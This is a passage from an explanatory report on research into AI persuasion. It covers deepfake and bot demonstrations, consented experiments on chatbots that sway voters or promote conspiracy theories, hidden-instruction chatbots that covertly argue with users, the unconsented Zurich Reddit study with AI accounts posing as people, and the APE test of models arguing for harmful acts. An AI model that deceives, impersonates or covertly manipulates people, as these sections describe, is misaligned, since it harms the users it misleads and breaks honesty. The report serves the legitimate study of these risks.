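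The timing undercuts this argument, however. When the FCC made its ruling, Kramer was still anonymous and the public had no reason to think the call was a demonstration. If the call prompted the ruling, it did so because it looked like an attack on an election. Any real attacker whose call made the news could claim the same credit, and it would be strange to count a ruling like this in the attacker's favour.

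GPT-4chan did even less to inform the people exposed to it. Kilcher told The Next Web that users were still discussing the consequences of having AIs interact with people on the site, but Kurenkov found that users did not bring up language models even after they had identified the bot. Much of the argument among AI researchers was about Kilcher's conduct, and comparatively little was about how forums should protect themselves.

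Private demonstrations seem more likely than public ones to have taught people something. Michael Moore, the chief information security officer for Arizona's secretary of state, has shown CivAI's material to election officials from the state's 15 counties. He told Pluribus News that many more people now say, "Oh wow, I really get it now". CivAI reports on its *Press* page that it has given more than 100 briefings to government and civil society groups. But reported reactions and a count of briefings don't show whether a live demonstration works better than a written briefing. Testing that would require assigning officials to one or the other at random and checking later what they understood and did. No such study seems to exist.

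CivAI describes its demonstrations as "simple, intuitive, and incontrovertible" evidence. That is a reasonable claim about what is possible, since an official who hears a convincing clone of a colleague's voice can hardly deny that voices can be cloned. But a demonstration doesn't show how often criminals use such clones or how many voters would fall for one, and a vivid one may leave an official feeling that those questions are settled too. The founders told Pluribus News in 2025 that they do not pitch specific policies to lawmakers, which limits the risk. The organisation has since argued publicly for an independent AI regulator and for policies on AI models that anyone can download.

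### Effects on awareness and trust

The Obama video is one of the few demonstrations whose effects researchers have tested. In *Deepfakes and Disinformation* (2020), Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick randomly assigned a representative sample of 2,005 people in the United Kingdom to watch one of three versions: a clip of a few seconds containing the insult, a longer clip that stopped before the reveal, or the whole video with Peele's explanation. They then asked whether Obama had ever really called Trump that name.

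Roughly one person in six believed the insult was real, and the cut versions did not deceive significantly more people than the whole video did. But a little over a third of the people who saw a cut version did not know whether Obama had said it, compared with a little over a quarter of those who saw the whole video. People who were uncertain also tended to trust news on social media less. Vaccari and Chadwick concluded that deepfakes may do more damage by making people doubt everything than by making them believe something false.

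The evidence for the first of these links is stronger than for the second. People were randomly assigned a version of the video, but their uncertainty wasn't assigned, and those who already distrusted social media may have been quicker to say they didn't know. Everyone saw the video in some form, so the results can't show whether the complete warning left people more or less trusting than no warning. They do suggest that the reveal matters, though more than a quarter of the people who saw it were unsure.

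Researchers at Indiana University found a different side effect in work published in 2023. They recruited 964 people online for two experiments about social bots, which are social media accounts that software at least partly controls. Each person looked at 20 Twitter profiles, half of them bot-like and half real, and tried to say which were which. Nobody told them whether they were right. They answered the same questions about bots before and after the task:

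| Question | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Share of social media accounts that are bots | 31.9% | 37.8% |
| Confidence in spotting bots (7-point scale) | 4.8 | 4.2 |
| Influence of bots on other people (5-point scale) | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| Influence of bots on oneself (5-point scale) | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| Support for the strictest regulation (second experiment only) | 27.1% | 38.6% |

Participants' first guess about how common bots are was already far above the available estimates. Twitter had estimated that 5 percent of accounts were spam or false, and a 2017 scholarly estimate put automated accounts at 9 to 15 percent. Looking at bots raised the participants' guess further. The researchers think people generalised from the few profiles they saw, half of which were bots. People can make the same mistake with any demonstration, because its maker picks an example that works.

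The drop in confidence is easier to defend. Participants' initial confidence had almost no relation to their performance, so many had been overconfident. In an experiment described in the University of Notre Dame's *AI Among Us*, people spent several days discussing politics on a private social network they knew included both humans and AI bots. They still misjudged which were human and which were AI 58 percent of the time.

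Most demonstrators want support for regulation to grow, as it did here, but this was a mixed success. The Indiana researchers found that the growth was associated with people's falling confidence and growing belief that bots influence others, and they warned policymakers that such opinions are not entirely rational. Their experiments had no control group, so some of the changes may come from asking the same questions twice. They also measured opinions immediately after the task, so the effects may have worn off later.

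GPT-4chan and the robocall were more like the Indiana task than the full Obama video, because the fakes themselves included no explanation. This is probably the worst way to raise awareness, because it gives people a reason to doubt what they read and hear without helping them decide what to doubt.

Misplaced suspicion can also harm people. *When Does the Public Become Suspicious of Bots?* (2026) examines which accounts people looked up on Botometer, a tool that estimates how likely a Twitter account is to be automated. They mainly checked ordinary, long-established accounts that posted about politics in English, rather than new ones. After being checked, these accounts went quiet more often than comparable accounts. Some may have been real bots that Twitter removed, but the pattern also fits people who stopped posting after strangers accused them of being fake.

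In autumn 2026, according to the Ukrainian article *Чому люди бачать ботів там, де їх немає* ("Why people see bots where there are none"), many people shared an unproven story that Ukrainian strikes on data centres had silenced Russian bots on social media. Renée DiResta, a former research manager at the Stanford Internet Observatory, attributed the story's appeal partly to the comforting belief that one's political opponents aren't real people. Someone who believes this has no need to consider their arguments, and a campaign to make the public more alert to bots can strengthen the belief without exposing any.

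## Persuasion experiments with informed participants

Researchers can also test AI persuasion on people who have agreed to take part. They can ask participants for their views before and after the persuasion attempt, and again months later, which the Zurich team did not do on Reddit. Such experiments have answered several questions that the Reddit study left open, although the team considered this kind of experiment unrealistic.

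### The one-conversation design

Most of these experiments follow the same plan. Researchers recruit adults through an online platform that pays people to take part in studies. They explain the study and ask for consent. Participants rate how strongly they agree with a statement, usually from 0 to 100. A computer then randomly assigns each participant to a text conversation with an AI instructed to change their mind, or to a control group. People in the control group have no such conversation or chat with an AI about something unrelated. Afterwards everyone rates the statement again, and the researchers compare the two groups' final ratings.

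The control group is necessary because ratings can change for reasons unrelated to the AI. Some people reconsider because someone asked them, and others click carelessly the second time. Random assignment makes such changes about equally common in both groups, so they cancel out in the comparison.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, used this design on a very large scale, and their figures make a convenient example. Suppose the control group's final ratings average 50. (This number is invented, but the effects below are real.)

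- An AI with the instruction "Be as persuasive as you can" brings its group to 58.34, an effect of 58.34 − 50 = 8.34 points.
- An AI with instructions to concentrate on facts and evidence brings its group to 60.60, an effect of 60.60 − 50 = 10.60 points.
- The better instructions are therefore worth 10.60 − 8.34 = 2.26 points, which makes the AI 27 percent more persuasive.

These effects are averages, so an effect of 10 points could mean that everyone moved by 10, or that a fifth of the group moved by 50 and the rest didn't move at all. People can also move along the scale without changing sides, as when someone goes from 20 to 30 and still disagrees.

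Missing data are a much smaller problem here than in the Reddit study. Hackenburg and colleagues lost between 1.7 and 3.5 percent of participants after assigning them to a group. When they assumed that none of the missing people had changed their minds, their main results held.

Participants who consent to a persuasion experiment are not always told everything about it. In the experiments on voters that Hause Lin and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025, people knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). But in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had people debate an opponent and told them only at the end whether it was a person or an AI. Their earlier working paper, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*,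 reports that everyone gave informed consent at the start and earned £2.50 for about 16 minutes.

### What makes an AI persuasive

In *The Levers*, Hackenburg and colleagues analysed more than 91,000 conversations between UK adults and 19 language models. The conversations covered 707 political issues, in areas such as healthcare, immigration and defence. The team varied the models' size, training and instructions to see which affected persuasiveness most.

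Models trained with more computing power were somewhat more persuasive, by about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase. But two versions of GPT-4o that were thought to be the same size differed by 3.5 points, apparently because OpenAI had trained the newer one differently. The team would expect a smaller difference from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

The team also trained models to persuade. The method that worked best used a second model, which had learned from 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies and the second model picked one. This added 2.3 points to the persuasiveness of two open models, which anyone can download. The smaller of the two went from about 6 points to about 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. This is worrying because a company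 can train its own chatbot to refuse to write propaganda but can't control a model running on someone else's computer.

The Zurich team's tournament among 16 drafts was a similar idea. But with commercial models such as GPT-4o, picking the best draft added only about 0.6 points, so the tournament may have helped the Reddit accounts less than one would think, although the two teams chose their winners differently. Training a model to imitate successful conversations did not measurably help. This is consistent with the Zurich team's results, in which the community-aligned model, trained on comments that won deltas, performed poorly.

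Among eight sets of instructions, the one that emphasised facts and evidence worked best. Some techniques with a good reputation among persuasion researchers, such as moral reframing (arguing from the listener's own values), did worse than just telling the model to be persuasive. The number of checkable claims the AI made was the best predictor of success, with each extra claim associated with a gain of about 0.3 points.

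Talking with GPT-4o was 41 percent more persuasive than reading a 200-word message by the same model. A propagandist who can get people to reply might therefore be more persuasive than the Reddit accounts, which usually commented only once.

### Personalization

The Zurich team had some reason to expect that profiling people would make the AI more persuasive. Salvi and colleagues placed 900 people in short online debates on American political and social issues, against either another participant or GPT-4. Some opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had this information, the odds that participants would agree more with their opponent after the debate were 81 percent higher than with a human opponent who lacked it.

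The 81 percent figure compares a personalized AI with an ordinary human, so it combines the effect of personalization with any advantage the AI had without it. Without the personal information, GPT-4's odds were 22 percent higher than a human's, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Dividing the first odds ratio by the second isolates the effect of the personal information: 1.812 / 1.219 = 1.49, or 49 percent higher odds. That would still be a large effect, but the evidence for it only just reached statistical significance. The 81 percent figure is also imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 26 to 161 percent.

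Later results suggest that personalization has a much smaller effect. In *The Levers*, Hackenburg and colleagues tested three ways of personalizing, including training models on people's demographics, politics and stated reasons for their views. Personalization added 0.43 points on average (interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than 1 point in any experiment. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The Reddit results are consistent with these findings.

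Salvi's team had only 150 debates in each of its four main conditions, so its result may have been due to chance. Its design could also have made personal information unusually useful. The researchers told GPT-4 to write only a sentence or two at each stage of the debate, which left little room for facts, so persuasion may have depended more on choosing the right argument for the person.

On balance, the evidence suggests that profiling has a small effect on persuasion. This weakens the defence of the Reddit study, because consenting participants were a far better source of evidence on whether profiling works. *The Levers* used personal information that participants supplied themselves, and it had enough participants to detect an effect of less than half a point. The Zurich team had far too few posts to detect an effect that small.

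### Voters in three countries

The experiments by Lin and colleagues are the closest of these to the threat that the Zurich researchers described, since they concerned real candidates in real campaigns. About two months before the 2024 US presidential election, 2,306 Americans rated their preference between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump and then chatted with an AI that supported one of them. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that the pro-Harris AI moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, while the pro-Trump AI moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump. The larger effect was about four times that of traditional advertisements in the 2016 and 2020 elections.

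Similar experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles moved opposition voters by about 10 points. According to Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion*, the largest effect was among 500 people who discussed a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelics. Perhaps AI has the most influence where opinions are least settled. Most Americans had made up their minds about Trump long before 2024, whereas few people have a firm position on psychedelics.

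The American effects are easy to exaggerate, because a likely Trump voter who moves 4 points towards Harris will usually still vote for Trump. Only people near the middle of the scale are likely to switch. David Rand, a senior author on the study, told Scientific American that a shift of a couple of points is "not a huge effect". Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, add that roughly a third of the effect remained a month later.

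The researchers also tried not to influence the elections. They debriefed everyone, and they chose at random which candidate the AI supported so that the experiments would not shift opinion overall. In the United States, the effects may not have cancelled out exactly, because the pro-Harris AI was more persuasive. But with 2,306 participants, any remaining shift was far too small to affect a presidential election.

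### AI against skilled people

The Reddit study left open whether an AI argues better than a person who is trying hard. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* by comparing AI with experienced people who had strong incentives, including up to £1,000 for the best performers. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the issues, and the researchers paid them to prepare for about eight hours.

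Participants did not know whether their partner was human or AI. The table shows how much each kind of persuader changed their views, compared with a control group that chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

| Persuader | Average effect (points) |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen crowdworkers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
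| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

In the coaching, debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and looked up what it would have written in their place. They made more factual claims afterwards, but their results improved so little that the change could have been due to chance. On average, the AI also did better than any of the 275 debaters and crowdworkers.

Most of the AI's advantage came from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Some of the gap may therefore come from the chat software, which did not let people paste in text or type while they waited for an answer, whereas a campaign could give its staff prepared paragraphs. But a propagandist has no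 reason to slow an AI down, so the full-speed result is the relevant one for judging the threat.

Participants in any of these experiments might simply report the change of mind they think the researchers want. To see whether people would act on what they heard, the team gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. People who had talked to the AI gave 21 pence more on average than the control group. Those who had talked to professional canvassers, from a firm that used to raise money for the charity, gave 7 pence more than the control group. Donating is real behaviour, but giving away part of a £1 bonus is a much smaller matter than changing one's vote.

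In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again. Among those who answered, the AI's effect on political opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. The human persuaders' effect on opinions was no longer detectable, and neither the AI nor the humans still had a detectable effect on donations. *The Levers* had found that between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. Most of the effect of a single conversation seems to wear off, so a conversation shortly before an election would matter much more than one months earlier. Nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would make the effect last.

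### Persuasion and accuracy

In *The Levers*, Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 of the AI's claims with a language model that could search the web and whose ratings closely matched those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81 percent of the claims as accurate. But whatever made the AI more persuasive also tended to make it less accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was told to concentrate on facts, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. The team estimated that an AI with every feature set for maximum persuasion would move people by 15.9 points, with about 30 percent of its claims inaccurate.

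The models' persuasiveness does not seem to come from the falsehoods. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Rand's explanation for the falsehoods, in Scientific American, is that a model that has to keep producing evidence eventually runs out of accurate evidence and starts "making up claims".

In the voter experiments in all three countries, the AI made more inaccurate claims when it supported the right-leaning candidate. Vargiu and Nai point out that this happened even though the models were told to stay factual.

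These results make it harder to distinguish persuasion from manipulation, because hardly anyone can check 25 claims during a nine-minute chat. In the contest with experts, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants whether their partner had "lied or made things up". The answers were almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false (a correlation of 0.05). An AI can thus deceive people without being told to and without their noticing.

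### Testing harmful persuasion and repairing it

An experiment in which an AI deliberately spreads falsehoods is harder to justify, because success means that some participants come to believe something untrue. For *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 3,996 Americans and included a remedy in the design. All participants consented after reading that information in the study might not be accurate, and they knew they were talking to an AI.

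Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. Only people whose rating was between 25 and 75 could continue. The AI then argued for or against the theory, and in most of the experiments it was allowed to invent evidence. Afterwards, everyone who had heard the case for a theory read a notice that the AI might have used false information. They then had a second conversation, in which a fresh copy of GPT-4o rebutted the false claims from the first.

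In the first experiment, which used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards, the AI raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for a theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against one. Among people who had heard the case for a theory, the correction then reduced belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. In the second experiment, one participant's belief that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour rose from 49 to 99 after talking to the AI, then fell to 10 after the correction.

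The experiments also produced information that defenders can use. GPT-4o with its normal safeguards promoted conspiracy theories as readily as the version without them. Telling it to use only accurate arguments cut the increase in belief by about two-thirds, to 4.6 points, without clearly changing its success at arguing against theories. The remaining increase shows the limits of fact-checking, because the AI could still mislead people by presenting true facts selectively. Among four newer models, Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro raised belief by between 16 and 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories despite its instructions, so belief fell by 14 points.

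For ethical reasons, Costello and colleagues had participants write a mock social media post and say how likely they would be to share it, instead of getting them to spread a conspiracy theory in public. Hearing the case for a theory had little effect on these answers, while hearing the case against it made people much less willing to share posts that supported it. These answers are weaker evidence than actual sharing would be, but collecting them didn't expose anyone outside the experiment to the posts.

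The evidence on the correction is limited. The researchers measured its effect immediately, when participants had just learned that the AI had probably misled them and could easily guess which answer the researchers wanted. Nobody checked whether the effect lasted. The first conversation also made people somewhat more inclined to believe other conspiracy theories, and the researchers did not measure this again after the correction.

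Even so, the participants got far more protection than the members of r/changemyview. In Akbulut and colleagues' terms, the correction deals with outcome harm, because it changes what people end up believing. It can't undo process harm, because the AI has already deceived them, but these participants had accepted that risk in advance, which the Reddit users had no chance to do. The correction was also inexpensive, because an AI carried it out.

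### Would people talk to the AI without pay?

Researchers recruited and paid the participants in these experiments, so the results can't show whether people would start such a conversation unpaid and stay in it. In the contest with experts, the typical conversation about politics lasted 14 minutes.

Participants in *The Levers* could collect their full payment after two exchanges but on average continued for seven, which is some evidence that people find these conversations interesting. However, they had already set aside time for a study, and Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that people would keep up such demanding discussions outside a survey. Vargiu and Nai add that real voters hear many competing messages and can ignore any source.

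Suppose a conversation with an AI moves people by 10 points, but only 1 percent of voters would have one without being paid. Averaged over all voters, the shift is 0.1 points. An AI twice as persuasive would raise that to 0.2 points, while getting 10 percent of voters to talk would raise it to 1 point. Better persuasion experiments can improve the 10-point estimate, but they don't measure how many voters would talk to the AI unpaid.

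The Zurich team was more concerned that informed participants would be on their guard. Knowing that the persuader is an AI does not seem to protect people much. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not reduce their effect. People who suspect nothing might still respond differently. Kalla's eight-week experiment, in which the effect was far smaller, is better evidence on that point.

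### Hatred

None of these experiments measured whether AI can move people towards hatred. The researchers asked about policies, candidates, donations and conspiracy theories. Some conspiracy theories blame a particular group, and believing one may lead a person to dislike that group, but Costello and colleagues did not ask participants how they felt about anyone. The experiments therefore do not directly support the Zurich team's warning about hate speech.

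Researchers could try to adapt the Costello design by measuring hostility before the conversation, after it and after a correction. The correction worked on conspiracy theories by rebutting false claims, but it would be less dependable here because hostility does not always depend on a rebuttable claim. If it failed, the harm would also fall on members of the hated group, who never agreed to take part.

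## Testing hidden persuasion with consent

Researchers can get consent to test hidden persuasion by disclosing only part of the truth at first. They can ask people to join a study, warn them that they won't hear everything in advance, and explain the rest at the end. Participants then agree not to know when or how someone is influencing them. The Zurich team said that disclosure would have made its study unfeasible. That is true of full disclosure, since people can't mistake a comment for a stranger's opinion once they know a university's AI wrote it. But several teams have tested hidden AI persuasion with roughly this kind of partial disclosure.

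### What a warning does to the results

*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) gives some support to the Zurich team's worry. In the study, 3,208 Americans discussed political topics with an AI that was trying to change their views. A randomly chosen group first read a short notice explaining that people can prompt language models to persuade and that the models may present information selectively. The notice reduced the change in people's views by 48 percent (interval 37 to 60), or about 2 points on a 100-point scale. Telling people which side the AI would take made no clear further difference. A consent form with a similar warning could therefore reduce the effect that researchers want to measure by about half.

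Warnings don't always work this well. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from an online catalogue. The software had randomly chosen a fifth of the books they saw to be sponsored. When people used an ordinary search page that listed sponsored books first, 22.4 percent chose one. When they used a chatbot instructed to promote those books, 61.2 percent did. In another group, the researchers told people that the chatbot would promote some books and labeled those books "Sponsored", and 55.5 percent still chose one. That drop could easily be due to chance. Perhaps shoppers are so used to sponsored products that they learn little from a label.

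All these readers had told the recruitment site Prolific that they were willing to join studies involving deception, so the researchers could write in the chatbot's instructions that users had "fully consented to being deceived". This was more or less true, although the readers had agreed to deception in general and not to this deception specifically. The Zurich team gave its model a similar but false assurance about Reddit users.

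Afterwards, the researchers revealed which books were sponsored and let people choose again between their book and $1 in cash. About a third had originally kept the book. Among those who had talked to a persuasive chatbot, that share fell by about 5 percentage points, so roughly one in seven of the people who had wanted their book no longer did. The debriefing let participants undo a choice they regretted, and the change in their choices gave the researchers another result.

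### Eight weeks with a persuasive assistant

The experiment that Kalla ran with Yamil Velez and Julian Nikolovski of Columbia University comes closest to hidden persuasion in everyday life. The team built a chatbot platform with the usual features of commercial chatbots, such as web search and voice conversations, and emailed invitations to almost 5 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. About 4,400 enrolled and spent four weeks getting used to the chatbot through small paid tasks, such as planning a trip or checking a political claim. They came to trust it slightly more over that time.

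The team then randomly divided 3,160 active users into three groups for the next eight weeks:

- 1,422 people used a chatbot with a hidden instruction to argue against their existing view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone with no conditions attached.
- 1,106 people used the same chatbot without the instruction.
- 632 people also used the chatbot without the instruction, but had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

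The chatbot had a hidden instruction to add a sentence or two for or against basic income, at most once per conversation and only after the conversation touched on a subject such as jobs, taxes or automation.

The team had expected almost everyone in the first group to come across the subject of basic income, but after five weeks only a third had. To create more openings, the team added an economic news story to every user's daily digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. It did this in all three groups so that they would still differ only in the hidden instruction. Exposure almost doubled, but by the end 40 percent of the first group had never seen the chatbot mention basic income.

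| | Hidden arguments over eight weeks | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude (standard deviations) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Change on a yes-or-no policy question (percentage points) | 1 | 21 |
| Typical length of the sentences naming basic income, per conversation | 54 words | 212 words |
| Increase in the feeling that the chatbot was trying to persuade (standard deviations) | 0.13 | 1.55 |

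The effect of the hidden arguments is barely distinguishable from zero. Its interval runs from 0 to 0.069 standard deviations, and the interval for the 1-point change on the policy question includes a small change in the opposite direction.

Part of the explanation is that people who never encountered an argument lower the average effect. The hidden instruction raised the share of people who encountered at least one argument for the assigned side by 51 percentage points. Dividing the average effect by that increase gives an estimate of the effect on the people the arguments reached: 0.034 / 0.51 = 0.067 standard deviations. (The team's figure, from unrounded numbers, is 0.068.) This is still only about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation, so the fact that some people encountered no arguments can't be the whole explanation.

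The arguments were also weak, because a passing remark about basic income in a conversation about household budgets is much less persuasive than a whole conversation on the subject. The effect may also fade quickly. It was 0.099 standard deviations among people whose conversations had offered an opening for such a remark within 24 hours of the final survey, compared with 0.059 among those with an opening in the past week. This evidence is only suggestive, because the team did not randomly assign who had such conversations or when.

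An earlier test on the same platform shows that a chatbot with a hidden motive can still persuade people. During the third week, before the main experiment, the team secretly gave some users a chatbot that argued that social media is good for mental health, while others got one that presented both sides. The team also paid people to discuss social media, so the topic didn't have to come up on its own. The one-sided chatbot moved views by 0.17 standard deviations more than the balanced one. The difference was about 0.10 three weeks later and too small to detect after nine weeks.

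This test also helps answer the objection that consent spoiled the main result. Everyone had agreed to the same terms, yet the social media chatbot and the open conversation both persuaded people. Even if the consent form had halved the effect of the hidden arguments, as the notice did in Orchinik and Rand's experiments, the effect without the form would still have been small, at about 0.07 standard deviations.

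### What the voters had agreed to

Participants gave consent at the start of the first survey. According to Kalla, the researchers told them the length of the study, the pay, how to join and that they might see persuasive information. That list does not include the topic or the chatbot's secret instructions. The review boards at Yale and Columbia deemed the study exempt, a category that US rules reserve for some low-risk research.

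The paper mentions no debriefing. If there was none, some participants never learned that an assistant they had used for three months had been deliberately arguing against them. This probably did little harm in the basic income test, since reasonable people disagree about the policy and the arguments hardly changed anyone's views. The social media test is harder to defend because, eight weeks later, people who had used the one-sided chatbot were still slightly less likely to agree that scientists consider social media harmful to mental health. A short message at the end could have told them that the chatbot had deliberately left out the risks. The Zurich team, which ran its experiment in secret, did ask to debrief the forum.

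The researchers did take some precautions. An automatic system alerted them to unsafe conversations, and they instructed the social media chatbot to stop arguing its case if a user seemed distressed.

### Hidden incentives in everyday advice

Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, used shorter conversations, more manipulative methods and a full debriefing. They recruited 1,035 people in the United States and Britain through Prolific. Each person chose an everyday question, such as whether to start investing or what to do about loneliness, and discussed it with GPT-4o for 5 to 10 turns. Participants rated their belief in a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

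In four of the six conditions, the researchers gave the AI a hidden incentive. The incentive was either harmful, such as making a lonely person dependent on the chatbot or promoting risky investments, or meant to benefit the user. At each turn, the AI could also pick from a changing list of tactics that included guilt, flattery and false urgency. In the other two conditions, it gave balanced advice. The researchers also varied whether the AI received a profile of the user.

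In the consent form, the researchers told people that they would talk to an AI and might encounter "mild persuasive language", and added that "we will not describe all study details up front". They treated this as authorized deception and limited what the AI could talk people into, avoiding self-harm, illegal acts and other extreme subjects. At the end they told each participant what the AI's hidden incentive had been, asked whether it was morally wrong, and explained the purpose of the study. Participants could also have their data withdrawn.

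Beliefs changed by about 16 points on average, but that figure counts movement in either direction and includes people who got balanced advice, so it doesn't isolate the effect of manipulation. The clearer result is that harmful incentives doubled the odds of a person moving towards the harmful belief. Nobody measured whether these changes lasted.

Shen and colleagues then asked four language models to read each conversation and predict the person's final rating. Accurate predictions would let researchers estimate some effects without persuading anyone. The models could often tell whose beliefs would change more than others', with correlations between predicted and actual changes of 0.38 to 0.46, which the researchers call moderate. But they were poor at predicting how much each person's beliefs would change. GPT-4o, the best of the models, was wrong by about 14 points on average. Predicting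 no change for every participant would have been wrong by about 16 points, the average size of the actual changes, and the other models did hardly better than that.

Existing tools for spotting manipulative language did worse. Most of their results were almost unrelated to how much people's beliefs changed. This is understandable, because a manipulative tactic can fail to change beliefs.

An earlier experiment of the same kind came out in February 2025, while the Zurich team's accounts were still posting. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025), 233 people discussed invented financial or emotional dilemmas with an AI. Those whose AI had a secret goal switched to a harmful option far more often than those with a neutral AI (about 42 percent versus 13 percent in the emotional dilemmas). The researchers told participants that the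 study was about personalized help with decisions and debriefed them fully afterwards. They also excluded anyone who reported a physical or mental health condition. This was sensible, but a real manipulator might seek out those people, so the results may understate the danger to them.

### Could consent have replaced secrecy on Reddit?

These experiments mostly imitate a company that secretly steers its own assistant. The user knows that the assistant is a machine but may not know what its owner wants. On r/changemyview, the AI accounts posed as people, including a rape survivor. Experiments in which an assistant slips in a remark about basic income can't show how readers respond to that kind of impersonation.

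Kalla's chatbot also had to wait for its subject to come up, whereas the Reddit posters had asked for counter-arguments. The effect of 0.034 standard deviations is therefore a poor guide to what fake accounts could do on Reddit. It is more relevant to the fear that an AI company could quietly shift public opinion, and it makes that fear less pressing for now.

Even as a model of a company's assistant, the experiment is not entirely natural. Participants earned $4 for each of the eight weeks in which they had at least ten conversations. This probably created more openings for persuasion than ordinary use would, but people chatting to reach a quota may read the answers less carefully. Fewer than one in a thousand of the people invited enrolled, and those who took part were more Democratic and more interested in politics than voters in general.

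The choice of topic also limits the results. The team picked basic income because few Americans have firm views on it, it comes up naturally in talk about money and work, and AI companies have a plausible interest in promoting it, all of which should have made hidden persuasion easier. The team expects smaller effects on polarized issues and in prominent elections. Abortion came up in only 0.04 percent of conversations and immigration in 0.3 percent, compared with 1.8 percent for economic problems. But a company that cared less about being discovered could raise its subject more often or argue harder. Even with this restrained attempt, users noticed the persuasion a little and were slightly less willing to keep using the chatbot.

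Researchers could apply the same approach to false identities. They could invite people to a private debate forum for several months and tell them that some members might be AI accounts with invented life stories, without saying which. They could also omit the stories from a random half of the AI's comments, as the Zurich team could have done. At the end, they would reveal the accounts and correct any false claims. Salvi's earlier debate experiment and the Notre Dame experiment included parts of this design.

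The warning might still make people more suspicious than they would be on Reddit. Researchers could measure this by randomly giving some participants a more detailed warning than others, as Orchinik and Rand did. If the extra detail made little difference, there would be less reason to think complete secrecy was necessary. If it made a large difference, the researchers would at least know that their results probably underestimated the persuasive effect.

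An experiment on a private forum could not show how an established community reacts to fake accounts, whether Reddit would catch them, or how people who would never volunteer for research behave. Only an experiment on the real forum could show these things. Whether the need for such evidence can excuse secrecy is a separate ethical question, but the Zurich team did not need it to compare personalized, generic and community-aligned replies.

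## Tests in which no person is persuaded

Even with consent, researchers can hardly try to talk people into joining a terrorist group or attacking strangers. For topics like these, they can use tests that don't change anyone's beliefs. Some count a model's attempts to persuade. Others have raters compare its arguments with older ones written by people, or have it argue with language models that play people.

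### Counting attempts

*It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Attempt to Persuade Evaluation (APE), which measures whether a model tries to persuade, regardless of whether it would succeed. APE uses 600 statements, 100 in each of six categories. The categories are harmless facts, harmless opinions ("Cake is better than pie"), controversial issues, conspiracy theories, undermining human control of AI, and clearly harmful acts such as kidnapping people for ransom.

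For each statement, the researchers instruct the model to persuade a user who disagrees. GPT-4o plays the user for three rounds of conversation, and another copy of GPT-4o decides whether each of the model's messages is an attempt to persuade. The main score is the percentage of first replies that contain an attempt. The simulated user only keeps the conversation going, so it need not change its mind as a person would.

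Every model tried to persuade on the harmless topics. On harmful acts, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku almost always refused. Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro made an attempt in around 30 percent of cases. GPT-4o did so in most cases, though its willingness varied by topic:

| What GPT-4o had to argue for | Attempted | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Torturing innocent people | 91% | 9% |
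| Physical violence | 83% | 16% |
| Human trafficking | 67% | 32% |
| Sexual assault of minors | 54% | 39% |
| Mass murder | 48% | 38% |

In the remaining cases it answered without trying to persuade. The team also asked GPT-4o for direct help with harmful acts of the same kind. It refused all 100 requests, although it had tried to persuade for 59 of the 100 statements in the matching persuasion test. OpenAI had evidently trained it more thoroughly to refuse to help with a crime than to refuse to talk someone else into one.

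Hatred of a group was not a separate category. The closest results are on violence and a conversation in which Gemini 2.5 Pro argued for joining ISIS. Researchers could add statements that express hatred of a group to the list without showing the replies to anyone in that group.

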